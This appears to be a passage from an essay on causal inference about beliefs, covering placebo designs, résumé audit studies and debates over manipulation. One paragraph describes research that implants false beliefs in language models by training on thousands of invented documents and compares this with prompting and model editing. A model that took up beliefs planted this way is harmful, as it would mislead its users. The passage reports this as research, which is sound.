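Van Ditmarsch deliberately leaves out both the liar's intentions and the morality of lying. He mentions that an earlier paper called any announcement that listeners accept, whether or not it is true, a "manipulative update". This is close to the causal sense of "manipulate", which is neutral, whereas in everyday speech saying that somebody manipulated Ana usually accuses him of wrongdoing.

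Causal manipulation need not be wrongful. For example, a teacher might take a class to the bridge, show them how to test timber and let them find out that the planks are sound. This changes the students' beliefs from outside but doesn't wrong them. If the school drew lots to decide which classes went first, a researcher could use the lesson as an instrumental variable, just as we used the lie.

Wrongful manipulation need not use falsehood. Suppose a ranger who wants some peace tells walkers that two people have drowned under this bridge. This is true, but he leaves out that they drowned in 1931 and that the council has since replaced the bridge. *Lying with Truths* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports a simulation in which language models were misled by posts that were each true but together suggested a false story.

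Philosophers disagree about what makes an influence manipulative in the moral sense. Some accounts tie it to deception. In the broad version, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) calls the trickery account, a manipulator tricks someone into a faulty state of mind, such as a false belief, misplaced guilt or too much attention to something unimportant. *Interpersonal Manipulation* describes trickery as the most influential account but rejects it. The account fits the ranger, who uses a true statement to produce a false belief. But nagging, peer pressure and emotional blackmail also seem manipulative, and they can work without tricking anybody. If a friend sulks until Ana agrees to take the detour, she knows exactly what he is doing and still believes that the bridge is sound, so he has manipulated her in the moral sense without manipulating her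 belief in the causal sense.

According to another family of accounts, manipulation bypasses a person's reason. Hypnosis and subliminal advertising would be clear examples if they worked as well as people think. An ordinary lie fits less well, because it succeeds only if the listener reasons from it. Ana takes the detour because she infers that crossing a rotten bridge would be dangerous. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, if bypassing reason means leaving it out, the definition misses most everyday manipulation, including guilt trips and exaggeration. If it means influencing someone in any way that isn't rational, the definition includes dressing smartly for a job interview.

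Gorin (2014) argues in *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?* that a manipulator can even rely entirely on good reasons and sound arguments. In one of his examples, a man plans to tell a friend an outrageous lie in two months' time. To win her trust, he spends those months giving her sensible advice, arguing soundly and criticising people who lie. Then he has to leave the country for good and never tells the lie. Her reason works perfectly throughout, and everything he tells her is useful. But Gorin thinks that if she later read his journal, she could fairly say he had been manipulating her all along.

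One could reply that he was only preparing to manipulate her, and that she would resent the plan rather than the advice. This is somewhat plausible, because the advice itself only helped her. But he gave it because of the plan, and he would have given her bad advice just as readily if that had been a better way to win her trust. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes a later definition by Gorin that builds on this idea, defining manipulation as influence that "deliberately fails to track reasons".

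By that definition, the stranger with the coin is a manipulator in both senses, and for nearly the same reason. The calculation works only if what he tells a walker depends on the coin and not on the state of the bridge, which is also why his words give her no good reason to avoid the bridge. The school drew lots too, but only to decide which classes had the lesson first, and what the teacher told them still depended on the timber.

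## Experiments that change beliefs by misinforming people

Researchers have run many real experiments like the invented one with the stranger at the bridge. Psychologists have passed off tonic water as vodka, and economists have sent employers applications from people who don't exist. For each design we can ask which belief the researchers set, what they kept the same, and which of the requirements for a good lie is most likely to fail.

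### What people think they are drinking

People who drink vodka usually know it, so the effects of alcohol are mixed up with the effects of believing that one has drunk some. The balanced placebo design separates them by crossing what participants hear about their drink with what is in it:

| | The glass contains vodka and tonic | The glass contains only tonic |
|---|---|---|
| They hear that it is vodka and tonic | True | False |
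| They hear that it is only tonic | False | True |

This has the same structure as the earlier table of bridges and beliefs, with a drink in place of the bridge. *Deception in Research on the Placebo Effect* points out that researchers have to deceive two of the four groups.

Marlatt, Demming and Reid used the design in 1973 to test a theory of alcoholism. The usual view at the time was that alcohol sets off a physical reaction in alcoholics that makes them lose control of their drinking. If so, alcoholics should drink more after a disguised dose of vodka, but not after tonic that they believe is vodka. The participants were 32 alcoholics and 32 social drinkers, all men. They thought their task was to compare the sweetness or strength of three drinks, but the researchers were measuring how much they drank.

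According to Miller (1995), in *Loss of Control Drinking In Alcoholics*, how much the men drank depended on whether they believed the drink contained alcohol, not on whether it did. This was true of both groups, but the difference was larger among the alcoholics, who drank roughly twice as much when they thought they had vodka. Each of the four conditions had only eight alcoholics, but a later study of dependent drinkers replicated the result. In that study, however, the alcohol itself predicted craving among the severely dependent, so the older theory may have been partly right about them.

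Miller adds that dozens of later experiments traced aggression, humour, sexual arousal and anxiety to people's belief that they had drunk alcohol, and clumsiness and poor memory mostly to the alcohol itself. Researchers later became more cautious. *Understanding alcohol expectancy effects* summarises a symposium at which one group, having reviewed the experiments on women, concluded that the belief matters in only a few areas.

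All of this assumes that participants believe what they are told about the drink. *The Influence of Placebo Effect on Craving and Cognitive Performance* (Galindo, Navarro and Cavas, 2020) describes how researchers try to convince them. In one experiment, researchers poured flat tonic from a vodka bottle in front of the participants and cleaned the bar with alcohol. In others, they put vodka on the rim of the glass. Many participants still aren't convinced. In *Effects of acute alcohol consumption on emotion recognition in social alcohol drinkers*, only 45% of those asked believed that their placebo contained alcohol. In *Alcohol‐Induced Disinhibition of Facial Responses to Pain*, a more recent experiment, 59% did.

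Hiding alcohol is even harder than faking it. *The effects of acute alcohol intoxication on the cognitive mechanisms* reports what 99 people across all four conditions thought they had drunk. Of those given tonic and told it was vodka, 73% believed it, compared with only 31% of those given vodka and told it was tonic. Everybody who was told the truth believed it. Being told "vodka" rather than "tonic" therefore raised the share who believed they had drunk vodka by 73 percentage points among those given tonic (from 0% to 73%), but by only 31 points among those given vodka (from 69% to 100%).

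A difference like this can mislead. Suppose that believing one has drunk alcohol slows everybody's reactions by 100 milliseconds, whatever is in the glass. Hearing "vodka" instead of "tonic" would slow the tonic drinkers by 73 milliseconds on average and the vodka drinkers by 31. The second figure would be smaller because fewer people believed the lie that their vodka was tonic, but it would look as if real alcohol weakened the effect of the belief. Dividing each figure by the change in belief, as we did with the stranger's warning, gives 100 milliseconds both times.

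Some people also try to counteract the effect they expect. Galindo and colleagues mention an experiment in which people who expected alcohol to make them worse at a motor task did better than people who expected it to help, perhaps because they tried to compensate. This doesn't violate the exclusion restriction, because the belief causes the extra effort. But a belief can then have two effects that cancel, and a researcher who finds no difference may wrongly conclude that the belief does nothing. The vodka on the rim is a bigger threat to the restriction, because regular drinkers may have learned to respond to the smell and might do so even if they knew that the glass held only tonic. Researchers could check this by giving the same glass to people who know what is in it.

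### Athletes and caffeine

Many researchers use only half of the design and give everybody a placebo. *Placebo effects of caffeine on sport performance* (Hurst, Hanssen and colleagues, 2026) combined 17 studies with 257 participants, most of them men. Researchers told the participants that a capsule, coffee or another product contained caffeine, and compared their performance with a baseline or with no treatment. The supposed caffeine improved performance by 0.49 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.28 to 0.69), which means that about 69% of performances with the placebo would beat the average performance without it. According to earlier reviews, real caffeine improves performance by between 0.16 and 0.63 standard deviations.

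That makes a false belief about caffeine look as effective as caffeine, but the evidence is weak. Hurst and colleagues rated none of the 17 studies as having a low risk of bias. In 13, it was unclear whether anyone had properly checked what the athletes believed. Some athletes had reason to be suspicious, because caffeine takes at least half an hour to peak and six studies tested people less than 20 minutes after the placebo. Those who did believe they had taken caffeine may also have tried harder to please the researchers. The placebo helped people lift a weight more times or last longer before exhaustion, but it made no clear difference to their power or speed of movement. Perhaps the belief affects when people give up more than what their muscles can do, though each of these comparisons covers only two to five small studies. *No Detectable Effect of Caffeine Expectancy Induced by a Placebo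 Capsule*, from September 2026, doesn't support even that, since trained cyclists who thought they had taken caffeine did not last detectably longer.

The full design requires researchers to hide real caffeine, which poses the same problem as hiding vodka. *Distinguishing caffeine expectancy from pharmacological effects* notes that participants can detect the caffeine from a faster heartbeat or greater alertness.

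### The same drug with and without the patient's knowledge

Researchers can study a similar belief without saying anything false. In an open and hidden design, every patient gets the same drug, but some know when they are getting it and others don't. A machine already connected to the patient gives the hidden dose. *Novel study designs to investigate the placebo response* explains that these patients know they will get the drug at some point, so the researchers conceal only the timing.

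The review *Justice for Placebo* describes an experiment with 42 patients who had just had chest surgery. All received identical morphine infusions, and an hour later those who knew they were receiving it reported less pain than the others. The researchers then stopped the morphine, again telling only some of the patients, and pain rose more steeply among those who knew. By the tenth hour, 14 of them had asked for more morphine, compared with six of the patients who thought it was still running. The pain scores are better evidence than the requests, because patients who think they are already getting morphine have less reason to ask for it, however much pain they are in.

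These experiments give every patient the same dose but vary whether the patient believes the drug is being given now. Patients who receive it openly almost certainly believe this, because it is true and they can watch it happen. The exclusion restriction, that open administration affects the outcome only through this belief, is less secure. In the version that *Highlights from the 2013 Science of Placebo thematic workshop* describes, a machine gives the hidden dose and a doctor gives the open one at the bedside. If a doctor's visit is comforting in itself, the measured effect of the belief will include the effect of the doctor's company. The obvious remedy is to have a doctor visit every patient but mention the drug only to some.

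The same account reports that a placebo given in full view of the patient relieved pain about as well as a hidden dose of the painkiller metamizol. The neuroscientist Fabrizio Benedetti suggested an explanation: the sights and sounds of treatment can release substances in the brain that bind to the same receptors as drugs do. If so, the effects of drug and belief may not simply add up. Suppose a hidden painkiller lowers a patient's pain score by 2 points, the belief alone also lowers it by 2, and the two together lower it by only 3 because they partly use the same receptors. In a conventional trial comparing the drug with a placebo, if both groups are convinced that they are getting the drug, scores fall by 3 points in the drug group and 2 in the placebo group. The drug then appears to lower pain by 1 point, although on its own it lowers it by 2.

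The balanced placebo design can test for this because it includes people who get the drug without believing they have. *Randomised Controlled Trials May Underestimate Drug Effects* reports such a test with the anaesthetic lidocaine, in which each participant went through all four combinations of drug and belief. As the vodka example showed, the test's reliability depends on whether participants believe what they are told in each condition.

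### Applications from people who don't exist

Researchers can change both the drink or drug a person receives and the person's belief about it, but they can change only an employer's belief about a job applicant's race. They can't make a Black applicant white to see whether she gets more interviews. Comparing real Black and white applicants doesn't answer the question either, because it is a form of conditioning and the two groups may also differ in where they grew up and went to school.

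Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan avoided this problem by inventing applicants in *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004). They answered about 1,300 newspaper advertisements in Boston and Chicago with nearly 5,000 fictitious résumés, and assigned each a name at random. Employers called back 9.7% of the applicants with distinctively white names and 6.5% of those with distinctively Black names. Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters used the same method in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (2022), sending about 83,000 applications to 108 of the country's largest companies. A distinctively Black name lowered the chance of hearing back by 2.1 percentage points. The effect varied widely between companies, and the worst fifth accounted for nearly half of the lost contacts.

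The experiment uses an applicant's name to set what an employer believes about her race, and random assignment makes qualifications the same on average whatever the name. In *Causal Effects of Perceived Immutable Characteristics* (2011), James Greiner and Donald Rubin suggest asking about the effect of perceived race rather than race itself, which makes the causal question manageable. Many statisticians doubt that it makes sense to ask for the effect of a person's race, because they can't say what changing it would involve or which of her other characteristics would stay the same. When the question is about perceived race, the subject of the experiment is the employer, and the treatment begins when he first forms an impression of the applicant's race. Whatever was settled before that moment, such as her degree, counts as background and stays fixed.

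This experiment clearly answers a narrower question. If a real applicant has no degree because she went to a worse school, and she went there because of her race, the experiment leaves out that loss because it treats it as part of her background. That is reasonable for a court deciding whether this employer discriminated, but not for somebody who wants to know how much being Black disadvantages a person over a lifetime. The experiment is also a case where a belief is easier to intervene on than the fact it represents.

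The main objection is that names also carry information about class. An employer who reads "Lakisha" may conclude that the applicant is Black and that her parents had little money. The callbacks don't show whether he infers her parents' poverty from her race or directly from her name. If he infers it from her race, that inference is one of the effects of his belief about her race, and the experiment rightly includes it. If he infers it directly from her name, and would have thought the same of a white applicant with an equally working-class name, the estimated effect of race wrongly includes an effect of class.

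Choosing other names only partly solves the problem. In *How Black Are Lakisha and Jamal?* (2017), Michael Gaddis asked people in the United States what race they associated with various names. They were less likely to recognise a name as Black if it was more common among the children of highly educated Black mothers. Researchers who avoid names that suggest poverty therefore end up with names that are less likely to make employers believe the applicant is Black. If only 60% of employers believed this, and all of them believed the other applicants were white, a gap of 2 percentage points in callbacks would mean an effect of about 3.3 points among the employers who believed the applicant was Black. Researchers can also put the same evidence of class, such as an expensive hobby, on every résumé. Employers may still interpret it differently depending on the name, but they have less to guess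 about the applicant's class.

Researchers can't do much to check the belief directly, because an employer who is asked what race he thought the applicant was will realise that she might not exist. They have to rely on surveys like Gaddis's, whose respondents aren't usually the people who read the résumés.

### Changing beliefs with the truth

By convention, experimental economists don't lie to their participants, although economists who send out fictitious résumés make an exception. They avoid lying for moral reasons, but also because people who have learned to expect lies from researchers will doubt the next one they meet, and so be useless for his experiment even if he tells the truth.

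Some researchers instead find something that many people are wrong about and correct a random half of them. In *Misperceived Social Norms* (2020), Leonardo Bursztyn, Alessandra González and David Yanagizawa-Drott studied about 500 young married men in Riyadh. Most of the men privately thought that women should be allowed to work outside the home, but underestimated how many of the other men in the room agreed. The researchers told half of the men the true figure, then offered to sign up every man's wife for a job-matching service. Of the men who had heard the figure, 32% accepted, compared with 23% of the others.

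The researchers changed men's beliefs about other men's opinions by telling them the true figure. The opinions themselves were the same whether or not a man heard the figure, so the design separates belief from fact without a lie. It also lets researchers measure effects months later, because a true belief doesn't need to be corrected. Researchers who deceive participants normally have to tell them so at the end of the study, which stops any long-term effects they might have wanted to measure.

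The drawback of telling people the truth, as with Ana, is that it only changes the beliefs of those who don't already know it. The Riyadh experiment shows what happens when men who underestimate support for working women learn the true level, but it shows little about men whose estimate was right. It doesn't directly test what men would do if they came to think support was lower than it is.

When the truth is uncertain, experimenters have more room to change beliefs without lying. Christopher Roth and Johannes Wohlfart studied how fear of a recession affects American households by giving different people different professional forecasts, all of them genuine. This method can raise or lower people's estimates of the risk. It also comes closer to deception, because a person who hears only the gloomiest forecast isn't told that other forecasters are more optimistic. Mentioning the disagreement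 would be more honest but would probably change people's beliefs less.

True statements can affect behaviour in ways other than changing the belief in question. Telling people that most men approve of working women might simply bring the subject to mind, or hint at what the researchers hope to see. Researchers can rule out the first effect by giving the other group a true statement on the same subject that doesn't correct anything. The second is harder to rule out when people know they are being watched.

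### When the belief hardly moves

Beliefs about a drink or a job applicant are specific, and people can act on them immediately. Psychologists have also tried to change much more general beliefs in a few minutes, with poor results. In 2008 Kathleen Vohs and Jonathan Schooler reported that people who had read a passage by the biologist Francis Crick arguing against free will were more willing to cheat on a test. Genschow, Cracco and colleagues (2022) gathered 145 of the many similar experiments that followed, 95 of them unpublished, in *Manipulating belief in free will and its downstream consequences*.

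Overall, the arguments and videos against free will lowered people's belief in it by 0.29 standard deviations, but some of the experiments compared them with messages in favour of free will, which strengthen the belief. Compared with neutral messages, the drop was 0.18. Combining a text with a list of statements for participants to think over had the largest effect, at 0.79, but researchers had compared that method only with messages in favour of free will. Making people summarise or rewrite the message straight away also produced larger changes. This may not always change what people believe, since somebody who has just copied out that free will is an illusion may simply repeat it on the questionnaire. The effect was 0.38 in experiments that measured belief straight after the message and 0.21 in those that measured it at the end of the session.

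Across 23 experiments, Genschow and colleagues estimated no effect on antisocial behaviour after correcting for the tendency of small studies to report large effects. The uncorrected estimate was an increase of 0.33 standard deviations, most of which came from the small experiments. They found no stronger evidence of an effect in the experiments where the belief had clearly changed, and no reliable effect on cheating, conformity or punishment.

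The uncorrected figure was suspicious anyway. If a message changes a belief by 0.29 standard deviations and behaviour by 0.33, and works only through the belief, then changing the belief by one standard deviation would change behaviour by more than one. It would be very surprising if an abstract opinion about free will affected cheating that much. The comparison is rough because the two figures come from partly different sets of experiments, but it suggests that either the effect on behaviour was exaggerated or the messages worked in some other way.

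These experiments are better evidence about the effects of short messages than about the effects of believing in free will, so we can't conclude that the belief has no effect on behaviour. Suppose that moving the belief by a whole standard deviation would change how much people cheat by 0.2 standard deviations, which would matter quite a lot to society. A message that moves the belief by 0.29 standard deviations would then change cheating by only about 0.06, and a researcher would need more than 4,000 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting the change. Genschow and colleagues acknowledge that one of their analyses found no clear evidence for or against effects on behaviour.

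Psychologists have also tried to improve school results by instilling a growth mindset, the belief that people can develop their intelligence. When Brooke Macnamara and Alexander Burgoyne combined 63 such studies in 2023, they found an average improvement of 0.05 standard deviations, and suspected that even this came from poor study design and biased reporting. Defenders reply that an average over all students obscures the benefit to some of them. They can point to a large American experiment from 2019 by David Yeager and colleagues, in which less than an hour of online material raised the grades of lower-achieving students by about 0.1 points on a four-point scale. This is good evidence that the material helped some students slightly, but it also gave them advice and encouragement, so it is less clear that the change in belief raised their grades.

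Knobe (2024), in *Changing Explanatory Theories vs. Changing Norms*, offers a general explanation as a hypothesis. People can change their theory of why something happens in ten minutes, but he suspects that such quick changes never affect their behaviour much. He thinks only slower changes do, such as a community changing its norms over a decade. He adds that briefly telling people how many others do something rarely works either.

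The men in Riyadh are a counterexample to any strong version of this, since a single figure about other people's opinions changed what many of them did. Marlatt's drinkers are a more obvious one. A better explanation may be that some beliefs matter more than others to the choice at hand. A man who learns that his neighbours won't disapprove loses his main reason for keeping his wife at home, while a student who reads Crick still has nearly all her reasons for not cheating. If this is right, telling Ana that the bridge is rotten should change where she walks, but a lecture on the unreliability of engineers might not.

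### Judging such an experiment

Four questions bring out most of what can go wrong.

- Did the belief change, and did it become the right one? A check on this is called a manipulation check, and a simple yes or no may not be enough. In *The Influence of Alcohol on Rumination and Metacognitions in Major Depressive Disorder*, 20 of 22 people with a placebo believed that they had drunk alcohol, which is an unusually good result. But on average they put their blood alcohol at only 0.2 to 0.4 parts per thousand, while the people who had really drunk some put theirs at 0.6 to 0.7. They believed that they had had a weak drink. This seems to be common, as *A meta-analysis of the effectiveness of placebo manipulations in alcohol-challenge studies* (2010) covers 44 studies and finds large differences between the two groups both in how many drinks they thought they had had and in how drunk they felt.

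- Did participants suspect something? Researchers should ask an open question about what the experiment was for before they explain it. In *Alcohol and morality*, they explained the aim first and then asked people which group they had been in. About 66% of the placebo group correctly said that they had been misled, but some of them may have worked it out only when they heard that there was such a group. Suspicion can also spread. *Using Placebo Beverages in Group Alcohol Studies* (2018) warns that when people drink together, one doubter may spoil the placebo for everyone else.

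- What else did the message, the drink or the name change? As with the walkers who already distrusted the bridge, side effects show up in people whose belief the treatment can't change. A smell of vodka or a visit from a doctor might affect them too.

- Who was persuaded, and did the researchers keep everybody else in the comparison? It is tempting to drop the people who didn't believe the lie, but they aren't a random selection. The people who believe that their vodka is tonic are probably the ones who feel alcohol least, so an experimenter who studied only them would underestimate what alcohol does. In the experiment on rumination, the researchers moved the two people who hadn't believed in their placebo into the control group, which meant that chance no longer decided who was in which group. It is safer to compare everybody who heard the lie with everybody who didn't, as we did with the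 stranger's warning.

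## When changing one belief changes others

Suppose the stranger convinces Ana that the bridge is rotten. Some of her other beliefs will probably change too. The council maintains the bridge, so she may decide that the council neglects its paths. She may also trust her map less, because the council printed it. And her friend crossed the bridge yesterday and told her it was fine, so she may start to think he doesn't notice much.

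We can work out how far these opinions should move. Ana thinks that one council in five neglects its paths, and that 30% of those councils' bridges are rotten, compared with 2.5% of other councils' bridges. She thinks a neglectful council's map has a 40% chance of being out of date, and any other council's map a 5% chance. She also thinks there is a 10% chance that her friend is unobservant. An unobservant person would call a rotten bridge fine 80% of the time, and an observant person would do so 10% of the time. Anybody would call a sound bridge fine.

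| What Ana considers | Its probability if she is certain the bridge is sound | Its probability if she is certain the bridge is rotten |
|---|---|---|
| The council neglects its paths | 15% | 75% |
| The map is out of date | 10% | 31% |
| Her friend is unobservant | 10% | 47% |

Ana's beliefs change together because each is evidence for or against the others. A council's neglect makes bridges rot, not the reverse, but Ana can infer either one from the other. Believing that the bridge is rotten can make her distrust the council, and distrusting the council could have made her suspect the bridge. The arrows in a causal model of her mind therefore depend on which belief changed first.

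### Effects of the belief and side effects of the lie

So far we have assumed that walkers who distrust the bridge still use the map and the signposts as well as ever. On that assumption, 15% get lost if everyone believes the lie. Suppose instead that learning the bridge is rotten makes 20% of walkers stop relying on the map, and that this raises their risk on the detour by 20 percentage points. The belief now raises the share who get lost by

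15 + 0.2 × 20 = 19 percentage points

Woodward, in *Reflections on Some Strategies for Causal Inference in Psychiatry*, distinguishes the total effect of a cause from its contribution along a particular path. Here the total effect is 19 points, 4 of which come from distrust of the map. Those 4 points still count as an effect of the belief, since the belief made the walkers doubt the map.

Suppose the stranger says that the council has neglected everything on this path, including the bridge. This time 70% of walkers stop relying on the map, and 15 + 0.7 × 20 = 29% get lost. The additional 10 points come from what he said about the council, so they are a side effect of his method. An experimenter who attributed all 29 points to the belief about the bridge would overstate its effect by about half.

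The stranger could tell a more careful lie, that a tree fell on the bridge last night and broke it. This explains the damage without blaming the council and clears Ana's friend, who crossed before the tree fell. Walkers who believe the story go on trusting the map, and 15% get lost. But they now believe that the bridge is broken, which is slightly different from believing that it is rotten.

Some of the spread is hard to separate from the belief itself. If Ana said that the bridge was rotten but saw no danger in jumping up and down on it, we would doubt that she believed it was rotten. Researchers have used spread as a test of belief in language models, the programs behind chatbots. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, implanted 24 false claims in a model, one at a time. One was that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F (the usual temperature is 350°F). After training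 on 40,000 invented documents that took a claim for granted, the model generally used it in related tasks, such as writing code for an oven, and in rough estimates several steps removed from the claim. A false law of gravity even affected its estimates of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. Asserting the claim in the model's instructions produced similar spread, but the model often abandoned the claim when challenged. Editing specific parts of the network, the method closest to surgery, often implanted one consequence of a claim without the rest. The documents came from descriptions that already included some of each claim's implications, so the model may not have inferred all of them itself. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) tests a compromise between instructions and document training, in which a model is trained to accept claims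 that appear in its instructions. These claims survived challenges better than claims in plain instructions but worse than claims implanted by training on documents.

### Eronen's objection

Eronen regards the side effects of psychological interventions as a general obstacle to finding causes in the mind. Eronen and Bringmann (2021), in *The Theory Crisis in Psychology*, argue that experimenters cannot change a thought or a feeling directly and have to use instructions, pictures or tasks, which usually change several mental states together. For example, they think it is currently impossible to make people feel less in control without also changing their motivation, attention or anxiety. Researchers also have difficulty finding out what else an experiment changed, because they learn about mental states only from what people report and do.

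Their main example is ego depletion, the idea that self-control draws on a limited supply. In a typical experiment, people who have had to resist a plate of cookies do worse on a difficult puzzle. Hundreds of studies seemed to support the theory, but when many laboratories repeated one of the experiments in 2016, the average effect was only 0.04 standard deviations. Even a large effect would not have established the theory, because resisting cookies may annoy people or make them less willing to try, and either could explain a poor performance without any loss of self-control. A later study tested another common way of tiring people's self-control, having them cross out letters according to complicated rules, and found no evidence that it affects self-control.

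Besides being fat-handed, psychological interventions are soft. *How do manipulation checks interfere with the inference of causal relationships?* gives the example of a frightening video, which leaves some viewers much more anxious than others. Eronen (2020), in *Causal discovery and the problem of psychological interventions*, also argues that findings about groups don't carry over to individuals.

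Under this objection, we can still conclude that a treatment changed what people did, but we can't infer from this that a particular mental state changed it. Eronen and Bringmann explicitly exempt experiments that vary something outside the mind and record its psychological effects, so the objection doesn't undermine the 7.6-point effect of hearing the stranger's warning. Nor does it undermine well-established findings whose explanation is disputed, such as people's tendency to prefer things they have seen before.

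This is enough for some purposes. A ranger deciding whether to put up a warning needs to know only what the warning does. To improve the warning, he also needs to know why it gets people lost. If walkers stop trusting the map, he can tell them that it is reliable, but this reassurance would achieve little if the detour is dangerous even with a map.

### How much of the objection survives

Many of the other changes don't interfere with the experiment. The lie might make Ana dislike the stranger and remember a bridge from her childhood, but neither need affect where she walks. Experimenters can often test whether the exclusion restriction holds, as in the experiment with the locked bridge, though Eronen and Bringmann are right that they can't simply assume it does.

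The examples of ego depletion and feelings of control also make the problem look worse than it is for specific beliefs. Psychologists haven't defined self-control clearly, so it is hard to say what would count as intervening on self-control alone. Bailey, Jung and colleagues (2024) raise the same difficulty about happiness in *Causal inference on human behaviour*, a review Eronen co-wrote. They ask how anyone could make people happier without also improving their mood. A belief about one bridge is much easier to distinguish from a belief about a map. We can ask walkers about each, although asking about the map might make them doubt it. We can also watch which way they go and how often they unfold the map.

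Softness is the least serious of the three difficulties, because the calculation with the stranger's warning allowed for it and Woodward also accepts causal conclusions from soft interventions. The difficulty about individuals is real, but it also arises outside psychology. A drug trial may show that a treatment saves one patient in ten without showing which patients it saved. Repeated tests on the same individual can help, but they are easier with objects. We can push a barometer's needle down a hundred times and watch the weather each time, but Ana would stop believing us after the first few lies about the same bridge. Repeated tests work better for beliefs that people form anew each time, such as whether today's coffee contains caffeine.

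Bailey and colleagues recommend comparing several fat-handed interventions that are likely to have different side effects. *Causal models and causal modelling in obesity* quotes a similar proposal for research on weight loss. Researchers can't randomly assign people to lose weight, only to treatments such as exercise or a new diet, which may improve health in other ways. But if several treatments that work through different mechanisms lead to similar weight loss and similar improvements in health, the weight loss itself probably caused the improvements.

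An experimenter could tell one group that a tree had fallen on the bridge, another that a flood had loosened its supports, and a third that a lorry had hit it. If about 15% of the believers in each group got lost, the most likely cause would be the belief that all three stories produce, that the bridge is unsafe. Woodward similarly argues that agreement between repeated studies is most informative when their circumstances differ enough to have different confounders. Three versions of the story about the neglectful council would also give matching results, but all would be wrong by the same amount because they share a confounder.

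This method can't remove a side effect that every intervention shares, such as nervousness at meeting a stranger in the woods. Disagreement between the groups is also hard to interpret, because one story may have had a side effect or may have persuaded people who were more careless, as the report that misspelled "engineer" did.

### Does "the effect of believing" have one meaning?

Epidemiologists have had a similar argument about body weight. Hernán and Taubman (2008), in *Does obesity shorten life?*, criticise studies that estimate the effect of obesity on mortality without specifying how people's weight is supposed to change. Exercise, surgery and starvation could all bring a person to the same body mass index (weight divided by height squared) but have different effects on how long she lives. In that case, they argue, "the effect of body weight" isn't well defined.

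Their argument relies on a condition that statisticians call consistency. Suppose a woman has a body mass index of 20 and lives to 85. Consistency requires that she would also have lived to 85 if somebody had assigned her an index of 20. But we don't know how she came to have that index, and if the assignment had worked differently, she might have died sooner. They therefore ask researchers to describe the intervention precisely enough to satisfy consistency, even if nobody could carry it out.

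In *Does Obesity Shorten Life?* (2018), Pearl replies that this confuses a state with the means of bringing it about. He takes do(obesity = x) to mean an imaginary minimal intervention, in which nature sets the relevant features of the body to x and leaves everything else as it was, including the processes that respond to those features. Diet and exercise have side effects, so changing weight through them may give different results. This makes the effect of obesity harder to measure, but it doesn't make it undefined. In a 2015 post on his blog, *Causal Analysis in Theory and Practice*, he compared the opposite view to concluding from the imperfection of telescopes that stars don't move.

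Pearl also explains why it is useful to know the effect of a state that nobody can set directly. No law can simply stop people smoking, but a government can ban cigarette advertising. The effect of advertising depends on local culture, whereas the effect of smoking on the lungs is much the same everywhere, so researchers who know what smoking does can use that knowledge to assess many different policies. *Causality and causal inference in epidemiology* also objects that, on Hernán and Taubman's view, high blood pressure and high cholesterol would no longer count as causes either.

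To apply both views to the bridge, suppose everyone comes to believe that it is rotten, but from different sources:

| Source of the belief | What else it changes | Walkers who get lost |
|---|---|---|
| A plain lie | Nothing, except what walkers infer from the belief | 19% |
| A rumour that the council neglects the whole path | Half of the walkers also lose trust in the map because of what the rumour says about the council | 29% |
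| A drug that makes people suspicious | All the walkers lose trust in the map, and many can't concentrate | 50% |

On Hernán and Taubman's view, the effect of believing that the bridge is rotten is undefined until we say which of these we mean. On Pearl's view, the effect is 19 percentage points, and the other two figures include side effects. Pearl's answer is better for this example, because the drug and the rumour cause more people to get lost for reasons unrelated to their beliefs about the bridge. If we want to know what would have happened to Ana if she had believed the bridge was rotten, we shouldn't include the effects of a drug she never took.

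Hernán and Taubman's warning still matters for anyone who uses the 19 points to make a decision. A council that wants to know what a rumour would do has to study rumours, because a rumour does more than make walkers distrust the map. It also spreads to walkers who weren't supposed to hear it, which spoils the comparison between the two groups. If it sends everybody into the woods together, they may follow one another and be less likely to get lost.

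Pearl's answer is also harder to apply if we imagine nature setting the belief without a source, which is the kind of surgery Campbell objects to. A plain lie avoids this problem because it gives Ana a source.

### An intermediate state that nobody can set

The same disagreement arises when researchers try to divide an effect between paths. We said that 4 of the 19 points come from distrust of the map. Pearl defines the rest, which he calls the natural direct effect, by supposing that the walkers believe the bridge is rotten but trust the map exactly as much as they would have if they had believed it was sound. No walker is ever in both situations. To calculate the figure from an ordinary experiment, we need an assumption that the experiment can't test about how a walker's behaviour in one situation relates to her behaviour in the other.

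In 2010 the epidemiologist James Robins and the statistician Thomas Richardson proposed a way to give such claims an experimental meaning. They considered smoking, which may cause heart attacks partly by raising blood pressure. Nobody can hold a smoker's blood pressure at exactly the level it would have had if she didn't smoke. But if nicotine affects the heart only by raising blood pressure, and nothing else in a cigarette affects blood pressure, an experimenter could measure the harm smoking does by other routes by studying people who smoke cigarettes without nicotine. The experimenter divides the cause into parts and changes one of them, instead of setting the intermediate variable.

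Robins and Richardson hold that the claim is testable because the cause can be divided. Pearl thinks the direct effect has a meaning even if nobody could make such a cigarette, because the model already specifies how the heart responds to smoking and to blood pressure.

The effect of a lie is unusually easy to divide into parts. The stranger can tell some walkers that the bridge is rotten, and tell others the same thing but add that the map comes from a different and very reliable publisher. If 19% of the first group and 15% of the second get lost, the 4-point difference is the part that comes from distrust of the map. We can observe it without intervening directly on the walkers' minds to hold their trust in the map fixed. This assumes that the added sentence does nothing else, such as making the stranger sound more believable or reminding people to look at the map.

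### Cholesterol, air pressure and belief

Eronen attributes these problems to psychology's "special subject matter", but some physical quantities have them too. Total cholesterol is the sum of several kinds, including LDL, which contributes to heart disease, and HDL, which tends to be higher in people with less heart disease. If a patient's total rises by 30 units, her risk goes up if the increase is all LDL, but may not if it is all HDL. Raising her total by 30 units therefore has no single effect on her risk, even if the treatment has no side effects. Two trials of different drugs that raise the total equally could find different effects on risk, and both could be correct.

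The difference here lies in the state itself, so Pearl's distinction between a state and the means of producing it doesn't help. But he accepts that an instruction such as "paint the wall red or blue" yields a range of results, and "raise total cholesterol by 30" is the same kind of instruction. He also says that researchers should describe obesity by several measurements, since body mass index is only a rough stand-in. For cholesterol, researchers can measure LDL and HDL separately and ask about each.

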